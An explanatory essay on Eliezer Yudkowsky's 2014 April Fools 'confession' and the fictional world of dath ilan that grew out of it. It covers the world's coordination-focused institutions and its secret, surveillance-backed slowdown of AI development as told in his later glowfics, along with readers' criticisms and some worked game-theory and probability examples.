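# Yudkowsky's "My April Fools Day Confession" and the origin of dath ilan

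## The 2014 post and what it claimed

Dath ilan is a fictional parallel Earth that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented for an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky is an American writer and a founder of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make powerful AI pursue what its makers intend. On 1 April 2014 he published "My April Fools Day Confession" on Facebook, with a copy on his Tumblr blog. In it, he claimed to be an ordinary man from another world, whose people had roughly Earth's technology but were far better at coordinating.

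After the April Fools' post, Yudkowsky returned to dath ilan in a 2021 question-and-answer session and then in a long run of collaborative fiction, changing a good deal along the way. The wiki entry *dath ilan* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, treats the 2014 account as a first version that he later "retconned", or changed retroactively.

### Yudkowsky in 2014

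Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley he had helped found. He worked on "Friendly AI", the older name for much of what people now call alignment. MIRI introduced him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement" in the front matter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly a self-improving AI might surpass humanity.

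In October 2013, five months before the April Fools post, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's starting point is that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI by itself. He did not expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it".

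Yudkowsky's main technical worry was an AI that rewrites its own code. Each rewrite could fail critically, because a mistake in the part that governs further rewrites can distort the system's purpose from then on. He did not trust testing to catch such mistakes, since a superintelligent system would operate under conditions that no earlier test had covered. Both the complaint about civilization and the interest in self-modifying agents reappear in the confession in fictional form.

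### The confession

The narrator says that he comes from dath ilan and that he found himself on Earth in the body of Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Yudkowsky's memories added to his own. He does not know why this happened or whether it had a purpose.

The narrator also claims to have been an average person in dath ilan with no original ideas, according to *Dath Ilan*, an older wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid on the rationality forum LessWrong. By his account, the ideas that readers on Earth took for Yudkowsky's discoveries were things he had picked up in dath ilan and was repeating as best he could.

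The narrator's haziest memories of dath ilan match the least finished research, which insiders would have enjoyed. He knows timeless decision theory because people in dath ilan talked about it so much, and Yudkowsky had written up that theory at length in 2010. He has had to piece together his work on "tiling agents", which build successors that keep the same goals, from much dimmer recollections. The draft on tiling agents that MIRI circulated in 2013 still had large holes in it.

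### Everyday life and coordination failure

The narrator also contrasts daily life in the two worlds. Yudkowsky and Ravid list movable homes, electric cars that drive themselves through tunnels, and cities with no streetlights. Red lamps mark the walkways, and even those go dark for 45 minutes each night so that people can see the sky. Schools teach people how to reason, which is supposedly how the narrator got "his" ideas. Yudkowsky and Ravid's list mixes the 2014 material with later fiction and leaves most items undated, but Yudkowsky was seriously arguing for at least the homes and the cars five years before the long fiction began.

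Yudkowsky's 2016 essay *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities* proposes a design for new cities. Houses would come from factories, as cars do, and sit on standard foundations with standard connections for water, power and data. A vehicle could move a house from one foundation to another. Someone who wanted to move would then need only a free plot, whereas a buyer today has to find a good house in a good location. Fifty friends could find a cluster of empty foundations and become neighbours. Yudkowsky admits that this raises awkward questions, such as what happens when 60% of a group doesn't want a particular person to move in, and he expects the first set of rules not to work very well.

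The tunnels show more clearly what dath ilan is supposed to be good at. Secular Solstice's *Dath Ilan*, a speech for a winter gathering, tells the story as a circle. Electric cars were slow to spread on Earth because a buyer might someday need to drive 200 miles, and batteries for that range are expensive. A shared fleet of self-driving cars would fix this, since long-range cars would go only to the people making long trips. Self-driving cars were slow to arrive because streets are full of pedestrians, deer and human drivers. Closed tunnels would have made the problem easy enough to solve by the early 2000s. But nobody puts ordinary traffic in tunnels on that scale, because petrol engines would fill them with fumes, and so the tunnels have to wait for electric cars. In the speech, dath ilan tries the whole package in a test city and then adopts it everywhere. (The speaker leaves out the cost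 of digging, which could keep a city's cars above ground however well its people cooperated.)

Game theorists call a situation like this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing alone. Some Nash equilibria are good. A coordination failure is a bad one, in which everyone is worse off than in another outcome they could have reached together. In the speech, the dath ilani learn about Nash equilibria at age nine and take pride in doing their part to get out of the bad ones. Secular Solstice's *Solstice Then And Now*, a text for another such gathering, gives Yudkowsky's name for this habit, "Doing Something Else Which Is Not That."

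Yudkowsky made the same diagnosis without the fiction in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its central term is adequacy, which means that a civilization's institutions reliably find and carry out the improvements its members could see are worth making. This is a stricter standard than the one economists apply to a stock market, where prices may be so good that no amateur can beat them. A hospital system can be inexploitable, meaning just as hard for an outsider to profit from, and still be inadequate because it leaves a cheap and well-known treatment unused for years.

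He traces inadequacy to three causes. Decision-makers may gain little from deciding well. People who need information may have no reliable way to get it from those who have it. Or a system may be broken in several places at once, so fixing any one of them achieves nothing. The housing essay already contains examples. A founder who puts a company in San Francisco can afford the rent better than most of the staff can, so has little incentive to choose somewhere cheaper. A new city, however pleasant, has to compete with places that already have a thousand employers, so nobody wants to be the first to leave.

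### The passage on AI

The AI passage is short and mostly inference. The narrator begins by noting that nobody in dath ilan talked about existential risk (threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence.

He concludes that the silence was deliberate. He supposes that dath ilan's "serious people" and the shadarak, an elite he mentions alongside them, had judged that the dangers would not get better if everyone was talking about them. His reason is that the serious people certainly had enough imagination to think of such things, which makes the silence "conspicuous in retrospect". The argument depends heavily on that premise, because a world in which nobody had ever thought of machine intelligence would be just as quiet as one that had hushed it up, and only the narrator's trust in his leaders lets him tell the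 two apart. He never reports that anyone told him. Three details came only in Yudkowsky's later fiction: how the leaders learned of the danger, an order called the Keepers that guards dangerous knowledge, and the screening-off of the whole past, which, according to the Alignment Forum, was not in the original post.

The related subject of "reflective consistency" and agents that can modify themselves got a surprising amount of publicity in dath ilan. An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to rewrite its rule for making decisions, it would leave the rule unchanged.

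Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, shows how an agent can fail this test. A very accurate predictor offers an agent two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory, the textbook rule, considers only what its action can still cause. Because the money is already in place, it takes both boxes and almost always leaves with $1,000. But if the agent learned of the game a day before the predictor examined it, causal decision theory would have it rewrite itself at once into an agent that takes only the opaque box, because that change would cause the predictor to put the million in. An agent that follows timeless decision theory chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure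 appears, including inside the predictor's model of it. It takes only the opaque box, gets the million, and has no reason to rewrite itself for this game.

This matters a great deal for an AI that can edit its own code, because its makers can infer little about its later behavior from a rule it would discard. The narrator guesses that dath ilan taught the subject so widely because its AI developers were relying on the theory and wide teaching gave as many people as possible a chance to spot mistakes. On his account, the leaders had found a way to have the whole population check the mathematics while keeping quiet about its application. He does not discuss a weakness in this arrangement. People who think they are solving an abstract puzzle can find a faulty proof, but they would have trouble noticing that the theory does not fit the machine someone means to build with it.

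Yudkowsky also writes that progress in computing on dath ilan had stalled about ten years before he left. He apparently found this unremarkable at the time. Having seen Earth, he is "reasonably certain" that dath ilan could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise.

When the narrator found himself on Earth, he guessed that if his arrival had any purpose, it was to deal with Earth's "intelligence explosion", the runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. He gives this as his excuse for not having introduced any of dath ilan's other good ideas. Support came so slowly that he first had to try to start the 200-year process of developing a shadarak on Earth, an effort he calls quixotic. The joke has some basis in MIRI's real history, since Muehlhauser told Karnofsky's group that MIRI had spent most of its existence on things like strategy research,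 community-building and rationality training, which other organizations had since taken over.

The narrator blames the slow support on Earth's failings. The 2013 conversation suggests that some of it came from disagreement. Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to build safety in from the ground up, and thought that more technical work would let them add it later. Amodei, who went on to lead the AI company Anthropic, doubted that a system would be dangerous merely because it contained a learned component that nobody could understand, such as a vision module.

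### Two developers

A slowdown in computing is hard for the same reason that tunnels full of electric cars are hard, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Two developers, A and B, are competing for a market worth 100. If both go slowly, there is no disaster and each gets 50. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other, but racing brings a 20% chance of a disaster that wipes out everything for both. The expected values are then 72 for the racer (80% of 90) and 8 for the other. If both race, they split the market evenly again, but the chance of disaster rises to 40%, so the expected value for each is 30.

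| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 72 |
| **A races** | A 72, B 8 | A 30, B 30 |

Racing gives A 72 instead of 50 if B goes slowly, and 30 instead of 8 if B races. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. Telling them that racing is dangerous wouldn't change their choices, because they already understand the risk and the payoffs include it.

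Any fine above 22 that A and B both believe in would make going slowly the better choice for each, because racing is worth an extra 22 to A in either case (72 less 50, or 30 less 8). The decision theory that dath ilan supposedly taught so widely offers another solution. If each developer has good grounds to think that the other is using the same reasoning, their choices will match, leaving only two possible outcomes, 50 each or 30 each. This requires a good deal of justified trust, and it fails as soon as one side suspects the other of reasoning differently.

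Dath ilan's stalled chips correspond to the top left cell of the table, with every chipmaker in the world holding back for ten years. The narrator doesn't explain how this was done. Any firm that stopped holding back would have grown rich, so the restraint had to bind all of them, and a rule that binds a whole industry is hard to keep from the public. Yet he worked out that there had been restraint only after he had left dath ilan.

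### What the joke allowed

Presenting the post as a confession on 1 April let Yudkowsky be modest about himself while being harsh about everyone else. Within about a year of his institute calling him the foremost researcher in his field, he said he was average and had thought of nothing new. But if an average man repeating half-remembered lessons counts as a pioneer on Earth, then Earth's experts have been neglecting things that a better world teaches everybody. The modesty is also a little self-serving, because it makes ideas he would otherwise have to defend as his own seem as if a whole civilization, though a fictional one, had already examined them.

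Being average is also useful because nobody can fairly press an ordinary citizen for details. He can report that the cars run in tunnels without knowing who paid for them, and that a subject is kept quiet without knowing who enforced the silence.

The April Fools' Day date shows only that Yudkowsky did not really come from another world. Readers have to work out how much of the rest he meant. He plainly meant the complaint about AI, since he had made it seriously to Karnofsky, and he later put forward the movable houses as a serious proposal. It is harder to tell whether he meant the post's approval of official silence. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he plans to describe the open problems of Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook, and by then he had spent more than a decade warning people that machine intelligence was dangerous. The narrator admires his home world for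 keeping quiet but does the opposite on Earth. These positions are consistent if silence is wise only where competent people are already working on the problem, since he was sure that was not the case on Earth.

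## How dath ilan became a detailed fictional world

On 1 April 2021, seven years after the confession, Yudkowsky invited people on Facebook to ask him about his home world. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, republished the exchange there as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" (ask me anything), leaving out repetitive or unproductive questions. His answers added detail to the world and, as Yudkowsky and Ravid note, changed some of its backstory.

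Yudkowsky again answered as a dath ilani. He explained that children in his world learn "coordinacy" alongside literacy and numeracy, so that everyone grows up able to recognize a coordination failure and help end it. Social norms there discourage pornography and discourage unhappy people from having children. Readers also understood him to mean that the islands Earth calls Japan serve as a place of exile, as Australia once did.

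Another answer was about novels. Dath ilani try not to offer people fantasy worlds more attractive than reality, so in a respectable fantasy novel the hero starts at a disadvantage and has to reform an awful place. Yudkowsky's longest story about dath ilan has this plot.

### The glowfics

Most of what readers now know about dath ilan comes from glowfic, a form in which several authors take turns adding posts to a thread, each writing for particular characters. A small picture beside each post shows the character's expression, and some posts contain only the picture. Yudkowsky writes as "Iarwain", and his co-authors use pen names too.

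Two stories from 2021 follow Thellim, a matchmaker from dath ilan. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes*, a catalogue of the shorter threads, credits both to Iarwain and Alicorn. In "a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court", Thellim arrives in Velgarth, the world of Mercedes Lackey's Valdemar novels, where some people are telepathic. She tries to help a man whose magical bond with his lover has been broken, and suspects that the loss caused a kind of brain damage unknown in dath ilan. In "but hurting people is wrong", she arrives in Eclipse, a version of Earth.

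Project Lawful, also called planecrash, began the same year. Yudkowsky wrote it with Lintamande, who had already written many stories set in Golarion, the world of the tabletop game Pathfinder. Project Lawful had passed a million words by the time Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong in *ProjectLawful.com* (2022), and one reader who finished it put the total at 1.8 million.

Its hero, Keltham, is a young man more selfish than most dath ilani. He dies in a plane crash and wakes up in Cheliax, a poor medieval country in Golarion that serves Asmodeus, the god of Hell. He sets out to get rich by starting an industrial revolution, and begins with lectures on logic. Carissa Sevar, a wizard in the Chelish army, becomes his guide and helps her government extract his knowledge while hiding what Hell does to people. Keltham is sometimes suspicious, but according to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, a fan-written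 guide to the story, he doesn't learn the full truth until the end of the sixth thread. He then decides that he would rather destroy all of creation than let the evil afterlives continue.

A third dath ilani, the medical worker Merrin, also visits Cheliax, in "a dath ilani EMT in queen abrogail's court", which Yudkowsky and Swimmer963 were writing by April 2022. Swimmer963 alone wrote "to face the death you're never that far from", which is set in dath ilan. Merrin pulls a man from the sea after he has spent 11 minutes under water. Doctors cool him to 18°C, rewarm him over 12 hours, and then spend days keeping him alive. The wiki calls this version of dath ilan "dubiously canonical" and warns that the story is full of veiled complaints about Earth.

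Yudkowsky published the short story "Lies Told to Children" on LessWrong in April 2022. Its narrator grows up among adults who teach deliberate falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Ravid list it separately from the other dath ilan posts because its connection to dath ilan is itself a spoiler.

### Seeing Earth from outside

Satirists have long had baffled visitors describe familiar places, as Montesquieu did in 1721 with two Persian travellers in Paris. People who grew up with an institution seldom ask what it is for, and a critic who shares their background has to persuade them that there is a question. A visitor can just ask, and the locals then have to give a reason that the reader can judge.

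In one of the glowfics, a dath ilani who has spent two years on Earth reports that Earth's civilization is "made entirely out of coordination failure". Individuals form groups that do not express what their members want. The groups form governments that offend every faction in them, and the governments close their borders to one another. The visitor had wrongly assumed that most things on Earth must already be about as good as they could easily be. People there respond sensibly to their incentives, but the incentives are so strange that the results make no sense from any wider point of view. The visitor decides that it would have been better to study Earth as an alien society from the start.

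The glowfics also apply the method to dath ilan itself. Yudkowsky's announcement calls it "rather innocent in some ways", and Keltham's innocence lets Cheliax fool him for a long time. When he tells Carissa that his world has no afterlife, she suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with it so its people can go to Hell instead of ceasing to exist. Keltham, who knows nothing about Hell, is delighted that she has spotted a trading opportunity.

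The device is limited as criticism. A visitor's surprise shows readers that another arrangement is imaginable, but it isn't evidence that the arrangement would work, since the author invented both the visitor and the world that formed the visitor's expectations.

### Governance and the Keepers

In the fiction, all of dath ilan belongs to a single society called Civilization, with one world government called Governance. *Planecrash*, an online review of Project Lawful, quotes Keltham's description of the system at length and adds that none of it matters to the plot.

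Keltham says cities in dath ilan have tried direct votes and elected leaders, and that both can work for fifty people but fail for ten thousand. Governance therefore builds its elections out of small groups. Each voter gives their vote to a Delegate, who needs at least 50 votes to take part and gains less and less from each vote beyond 200. Delegates choose Electors, who each speak for 4,000 to 25,000 voters. Electors choose Representatives, who each speak for 300,000 to 3,000,000. The nine candidates with the most voters behind them become the Legislators.

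If all of dath ilan's one billion people voted, and each official spoke for a hundred members of the layer below, there would be ten million Delegates, 100,000 Electors and 1,000 Representatives. This matches Keltham's figure of about a thousand Representatives. The design is meant to protect conversation between layers. A voter who is unhappy with Civilization can talk to a Delegate who has time to answer, and that Delegate can have a long talk with an Elector.

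A voter can drop a Delegate at once but must wait 60 days to add a new one, so a charismatic newcomer cannot suddenly take over the government. Anyone who has held one of these elected posts can never work in another branch of Governance afterwards, which stops the people at the top from rewarding obedient Delegates with jobs. Every regulation needs a Legislator who has read it aloud and accepted the blame if it goes wrong. When that Legislator retires, the regulation lapses unless a successor reads it aloud too.

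The Keepers, an order of people with far more rigorous training in reasoning, act as a counterweight. For example, if the Legislators and the Chief Executive order the head of the military to crush all resistance, a Keeper who has sworn an oath can prevent them from firing, demoting or underpaying that officer for refusing. This arrangement still depends on trust, now in the Keepers' honesty, which the fiction largely assumes.

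The last safeguard is the public. Every year, dath ilan rehearses a revolt in its "Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government" festival, and Keltham says that Civilization spends more on being able to defeat a corrupt military than on the military itself. A tyrant can survive even when nearly everyone wants him gone, because whoever rebels first will probably be crushed, so each person waits for the others. Keltham expects dath ilani to settle on an obvious date without discussing it, such as a solar eclipse or the last day of the year, and to rise up together. The yearly rehearsal would give each of them good reason to believe that the others would join.

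### Money, death and the past

Yudkowsky and Ravid's list of dath ilan's taxes has no income tax. Governance taxes land value, marketing, and goods that people buy for status. Economists have long liked land value taxes because they don't reduce the supply of land, whereas a tax on wages may lead people to work less. Dath ilani have no banks like Earth's. They keep their savings in shares, and the system automatically sells some of those shares whenever they buy something.

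They also rely on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices can be read as probabilities. One market concerns whether Civilization will ever revive its dead. Dath ilan freezes nearly everyone who dies, along with chimpanzees and other hominids, in the hope that later technology can restore them, and Keltham describes this as an absolute right that no crime can forfeit. A killer who does not want the victim to be gone for good can call the Surreptitious Head Removers, a government service that takes the head for freezing and is sworn not to report the crime. The joke rests on a serious calculation. If freezing works, a murder with a preserved head is closer to a very long absence than to a death, so Civilization would rather save the victim than catch the killer.

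Dath ilan's strangest institution is the history screen. Dath ilan has hidden all its old books and mothballed its old cities, so almost nobody alive knows what the past was like. In his announcement, Yudkowsky says only that this happened "for mysterious reasons". Yudkowsky and Ravid point out that, in the stories, the screen means characters such as Keltham have never read about slavery, tyranny or badly run states in their own history, so they have to work out Golarion or Earth from what they see.

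The 2014 post included neither the screen nor the Keepers. The Keepers, a named order with a fixed place in the constitution, took over the role of the "serious people" and the shadarak. Much of the rest seems to have developed as the stories required. Readers of Project Lawful recall Yudkowsky asking on Twitter for the best way to do a particular thing and using the replies as inspiration for Civilization.

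### A world of unusually clever people

In Yudkowsky and Ravid's account, dath ilan has one billion people with an average IQ of 143 on Earth's scale, a score that about one person in 500 on Earth reaches. Dath ilan reached this average through an unknown number of generations of "heritage optimization", in which the government pays people with desirable traits to have more children but does not forbid others from having children. Its population is smaller than Earth's because cleverer and better coordinated people did not need Earth's numbers to reach roughly Earth's technology.

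In Project Lawful, Keltham sees himself as a victim of this policy. He believes that Civilization will not pay him to have children because he is too selfish, and he means to prove it wrong by becoming rich enough to have 144 of them with about two dozen wives. Much later, the narration reveals that at 20 he would have learned that Civilization did want more people like him, because he feels things strongly and is easily made happy. The revelation reflects well on both Keltham and Civilization, whose judgment turns out to have been better than his, but it also means that the story never has to defend the policy to someone who was really turned down.

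### What readers objected to

The 2021 session drew admiration and a good deal of irritation. One reader said dath ilan felt less like a world of economists than a world where everyone agreed with Yudkowsky about everything. The reader also doubted that norms alone could suppress pornography or stop unhappy people from having children. People who ignored the second norm would leave more descendants than people who obeyed it, so the habit of obeying might die out.

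A defender replied that culture can do a lot without force. Another reader came close to conceding the criticism by joking that Yudkowsky naturally shares the tastes of the place where he grew up. The *Planecrash* review describes dath ilan's premise as a world whose average person is Yudkowsky, which guarantees that dath ilan agrees with him. A more useful response came from a reader who had started asking new acquaintances what a world would be like if they were its average person. As an answer to that question, dath ilan is one of many possible worlds, and readers don't have to like it.

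Several people complained that Yudkowsky kept describing results without explaining how dath ilan achieved them. When asked how his world handled a problem, he would reply that its people were good at economics or coordination, so the problem never came up, or that everyone would notice it and fix it. One reader found this close to bragging, since these problems persist on Earth because they are hard. Another gave the example of replacing untrained jurors with expert detectives to show how an obvious improvement can fail. Detectives rarely find out for certain whether they were right, so they can grow confident in bad methods and convict innocent people.

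Project Lawful answers part of this complaint by describing mechanisms, such as the layers of Delegates and the 60-day wait, that a reader can check for ways to cheat. Keltham still cannot explain how a world like Earth would get from its present institutions to these, which the story justifies by having the history screen hide dath ilan's past from him.

The IQ figure disappointed some readers who had liked the earlier version. One had seen dath ilan as a picture of how Earth might be if things had gone a little differently, and found it much less compelling once its people were all so clever. That reader objected slightly less after realizing that the cleverness came from a policy Earth could have started centuries ago. But paying for the right births over many generations, without favouritism or abuse, requires a government that is already very well run. If good government also needs clever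 citizens, Earth faces the same sort of circular problem as with the electric cars and their tunnels.

It is also unclear whether greater intelligence would help. One reader imagined a smarter US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides whether new medicines may be sold. Its staff would catch more errors in each application, but the drug companies' staff would make fewer obvious errors and hide the rest better, so patients would be no better off. On this view, the problem is each side's incentives, and smarter people would only compete harder.

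The reply was that many such traps persist because the public misunderstands them. Voters who understood supply and demand would not support housing rules that make homes scarcer, and voters who could weigh the deaths caused by slow drug approvals against those caused by bad drugs would want a different FDA. This argument is persuasive when people keep a bad rule in place by mistake. It is less persuasive for the two developers in the earlier example, who understood their situation perfectly and raced anyway. Even there, economic education might produce voters willing to impose the fine that would stop them both.

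## How the fiction says dath ilan handles AI and other dangers

In Yudkowsky's later glowfics, a few hundred officials decide how dath ilan will handle AI at a closed meeting. Although dath ilan's voters are well educated, most of them never learn that there was anything to decide. The glowfics show how this secrecy began. The narrator of the 2014 post had only inferred from his world's silence that its leaders were hiding something.

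The danger they are hiding is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Dath ilan treats the idea of AGI as an infohazard, true information that does harm when it spreads.

### The Keeper's warning

The scene takes place a few generations before the time of Thellim, the matchmaker. The highest Keeper calls the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting, and soon she and the Nine call an emergency closed assembly of the 324 Representatives. (Keltham's lecture on Governance puts the number of Representatives at about a thousand, so either the body grew or Yudkowsky changed his mind.) The Keeper tells the Representatives that the universe has turned out to be harsher and more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

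She wants Governance to slow or halt several major technologies and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anybody had ever considered allowing. She also wants about a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, to disappear from public life. They would seem to burn out or retire, but would actually work on a secret project under maximum security.

She doesn't tell the Representatives why. She could in principle explain her reasoning, but Civilization has no way yet to stop the information from spreading, and telling 324 people now would add a noticeable risk. The Representatives have to decide on the word of the Keeper and the nine Legislators standing beside her.

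The measures depend on one another. A halt without surveillance would give an advantage to anyone willing to work in secret, and a research project without a halt would have to finish before somebody outside it built the dangerous machine. With both the halt and surveillance in place, the project has no rival like the second developer in the earlier example, so it has no deadline. Readers discussing the stories stress that dath ilan's researchers are still working on alignment generations later and can take as long as they need.

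### Why the Representatives believed her

The Keeper then kills herself by destroying her own brain. Dath ilan freezes nearly everyone who dies, so she is giving up any chance of revival. This makes the Representatives take her proposal more seriously, and they carry it out.

In his narration, Yudkowsky gives a reason why the Representatives shouldn't have destroyed themselves to win support for a policy. If this worked, only people willing to do it would become leaders, and Civilization would be trading something sacred for something that isn't. The sensible response is to ignore any such act, and sensible people would foresee this and never try it. One reader therefore complained that the Representatives break a rule that dath ilan teaches, at least in outline, to every child.

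Yudkowsky reasons similarly about threats. According to the *Planecrash* review, he favours ignoring threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them, but he also wants agents to commit to deterring attacks. The reviewer points out that one side's deterrent can look like a threat to the other, and suspects that nobody has worked out the mathematics for telling them apart. The Representatives have a similar problem, because the same death can be both an attempt to pressure them and evidence.

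Another reader defended the Representatives by arguing that the highest Keeper's death was evidence of the danger. The narration objects to the incentives that heeding her would create "in the world that was most probably the case", which allows for an improbable world where the danger matters more than the incentives. A Keeper would not die frivolously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Representatives had put the chance of a danger this bad at 1 in 100 and the chance of the highest Keeper going mad at 1 in 10,000. If she would have done the same thing in either case, and in no other, then her death leaves them with odds of 100 to 1 that the danger is real.

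This defence works only once, or at least less well each time. Her death is strong evidence because everyone expected such an act to fail as a tactic. Once it has succeeded, the next leader with a doubtful proposal has some reason to copy her. The Representatives could reduce this risk by never telling anyone what had persuaded them, and they had to keep the meeting secret anyway.

### Clues in ordinary life

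The secret affects even people who know nothing about it. When someone in the 2021 question session asked what the parallel Earth's biggest problem was, Yudkowsky, in character, said he would assume that its "Senior Very Serious People" were worried about AGI. He pointed to the silence and the slow computers, both of which he had mentioned in 2014, and to his general education, which had somehow prepared him to draw the right conclusions as soon as anyone on Earth raised the subject.

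That education included a lot about orthogonality, the idea that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. It also covered Goodhart's curse, in which a powerful search for high scores on an imperfect measure tends to find the cases where the measure goes wrong. Teachers presented both as lessons about hypothetical aliens and badly run economies.

Keltham notices in Golarion, only after he has met gods, that he knows no standard speculations about superhumanly capable agents, although many people could have thought of some and they lead to interesting questions. He wonders whether dath ilan once had gods, and whether it screened off its history to stop people from learning enough to pray to them.

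Keltham has also seen the Keepers interfere with the teaching of computer science. Dath ilan uses prediction markets to choose policies. Traders bet on what will happen if Civilization adopts a policy, and they get their money back if Civilization doesn't adopt it. In one market, they bet on whether people would later vote that pushing harder to teach "computer-science" to average children had been a bad idea. The Keepers bet that people would, and never explained why. Keltham's best guess is that the subject damages some people's thinking in a way the Keepers would rather not describe. He says that whatever they bid against "largely doesn't get done", and he admits that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole world this way.

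Dath ilan also handled nuclear weapons through the Keepers. On Earth, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Early in 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but a French team published anyway. His counterpart in dath ilan also had the idea for the weapons, and she talked to the Keepers before she eventually told Governance. The Keepers could therefore consider who should know, and when, before Governance learned of a weapon it couldn't forget and might want. One reader supposed that a fair number of dath ilani think of AGI themselves and also take the idea to the Keepers.

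### The 97 percent figure

According to Keltham, only about a hundred people a year die permanently. Everyone else is cryonically preserved until Civilization is powerful enough to revive them, and prediction markets give a 97% chance of that happening. He finds that number ridiculously high for a forecast about the distant future. He says the Keepers apparently think they could make thirty such statements and be wrong once.

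Yudkowsky specifies that the market's 97% is the final probability that the frozen people actually come back, so it already allows for everything that could go wrong. Civilization has to survive, the bodies have to stay safe, the freezing has to have kept what matters in the brain, and somebody has to learn how to restore it. For all four to have a 97% chance together, each must have at least a 97% chance. If the four were equally likely, each given that the earlier ones had succeeded, each would need about 99.2%. So the market implies that dath ilan is at least 97% likely to survive, including any danger from AI.

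A 97% chance of revival doesn't imply that dath ilan will solve alignment, because a careful Civilization might never build AGI and still learn to revive people by slower methods. What the 97% implies about alignment depends on how likely that is. If *a* is the chance of solving alignment and *r* is the chance of revival without solving it, the total chance of revival is at most *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, which assumes that solving alignment guarantees revival. For the total to be 0.97, *a* must be at least (0.97 − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

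| Chance of revival without solving alignment | Lowest possible chance of solving alignment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 97% | 0% |

Readers disagreed about which row applies. One thought the brain was too complex for anyone to be 97% sure of reviving people without counting on some strong form of AI. A second doubted that anyone could be that sure without having already revived a few people, because even a perfectly aligned superhuman AI might find that the frozen were beyond saving. A third replied that readers are meant to assume dath ilan got the freezing right, so the only remaining task is to read and rebuild what was preserved.

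In 2022, a reader collected the AI passages from the post and the glowfics. According to a note in the collection, Yudkowsky privately confirmed to the reader that he meant the stronger claim, that dath ilan would actually solve alignment in 97% of worlds. That settles what he believes about dath ilan, but nobody could have inferred it from Keltham's speech.

Some readers were skeptical, and one asked why a world whose average person resembles Yudkowsky should succeed at something Yudkowsky has failed to do. The reply was that the average person wouldn't be doing the work. If IQ in dath ilan varies as much as it does on Earth, someone three standard deviations above its average of 143 would have an IQ of 188. If the bell curve holds that far out, about 1.35 million of its billion people would reach that level, compared with fewer than twenty people on Earth. Another reader thought this missed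 the point, because Earth's problem is that its incentives favor building AI recklessly over building it carefully.

### A thousand small dangers

The most persistent sceptic had a different objection to the 97% figure. Keeping millions of frozen people safe for centuries means avoiding every possible disaster, and there are a great many. If there were a thousand independent dangers, each with probability *p*, the chance of escaping all of them would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For that to equal 97%, *p* must be about 0.003%, or roughly 1 in 33,000.

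The sceptic's suggestions for ways the system could fail included a saboteur, a political faction that brings back permanent death as a punishment, and a gradual loss of faith as the frozen outnumber the living. Small systems can fail for more trivial reasons. On the anniversary of a 1983 false nuclear alarm, LessWrong gives members a button that takes down its front page, and one year someone pressed it because of a message from a user with "admin" in the name.

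Others thought 97% was reasonable, and one was surprised that it wasn't higher. Natural disasters hardly affect the figure. A reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which over a thousand years come to about 1 in 1,000 for a supervolcano, 1 in 100,000 for an asteroid or comet, and 1 in 100 million for an exploding star. Together these make up about a thirtieth of the 3% chance of failure implied by the market. Nobody offered comparable figures for saboteurs and factions.

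The calculation also changes if the dangers are not independent. A corrupt Governance might allow dozens of disasters that a sound one would have stopped. In the extreme case, all thousand dangers would strike in the same 3% of futures, and each could then have a probability of 3% instead of 0.003%. Someone who already trusts dath ilan's institutions to catch nearly everything will therefore find the 97% much easier to believe.

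### Can a market price a secret?

The figure comes from a market in which most traders have never heard of AGI, the greatest danger, so their bets can't take account of it. If those traders supply most of the money, the price leaves AGI out. If the Keepers have enough money to outbid them all, the price is, as one reader put it, a press statement from the Keepers.

Keltham more or less agrees. He would have called the figure unreasonable if the markets had not been flagged as open to Keepers, and he takes it to reflect abilities known only to the Keepers. A defender of the arrangement suggested that ordinary people don't bet against traders they know are better informed, so the Keepers wouldn't need to outbid anyone. Another suggested that the Keepers have their own market. The number could be accurate in either case, but the public still couldn't check it, because anyone who distrusts the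 Keepers has no separate source for the estimate.

Betting on a secret also gives some of it away. The Keepers might try to avoid this by betting as they would if they didn't know about AGI. But Civilization uses the betting prices to make decisions, so a disguised bet could lead it to speed up computing, which the secret is meant to prevent. One reader concluded that the Keepers have to show openly that something is a bad idea and rely on their reputation to stop people from asking why. This fits how they opposed the computer-science lessons.

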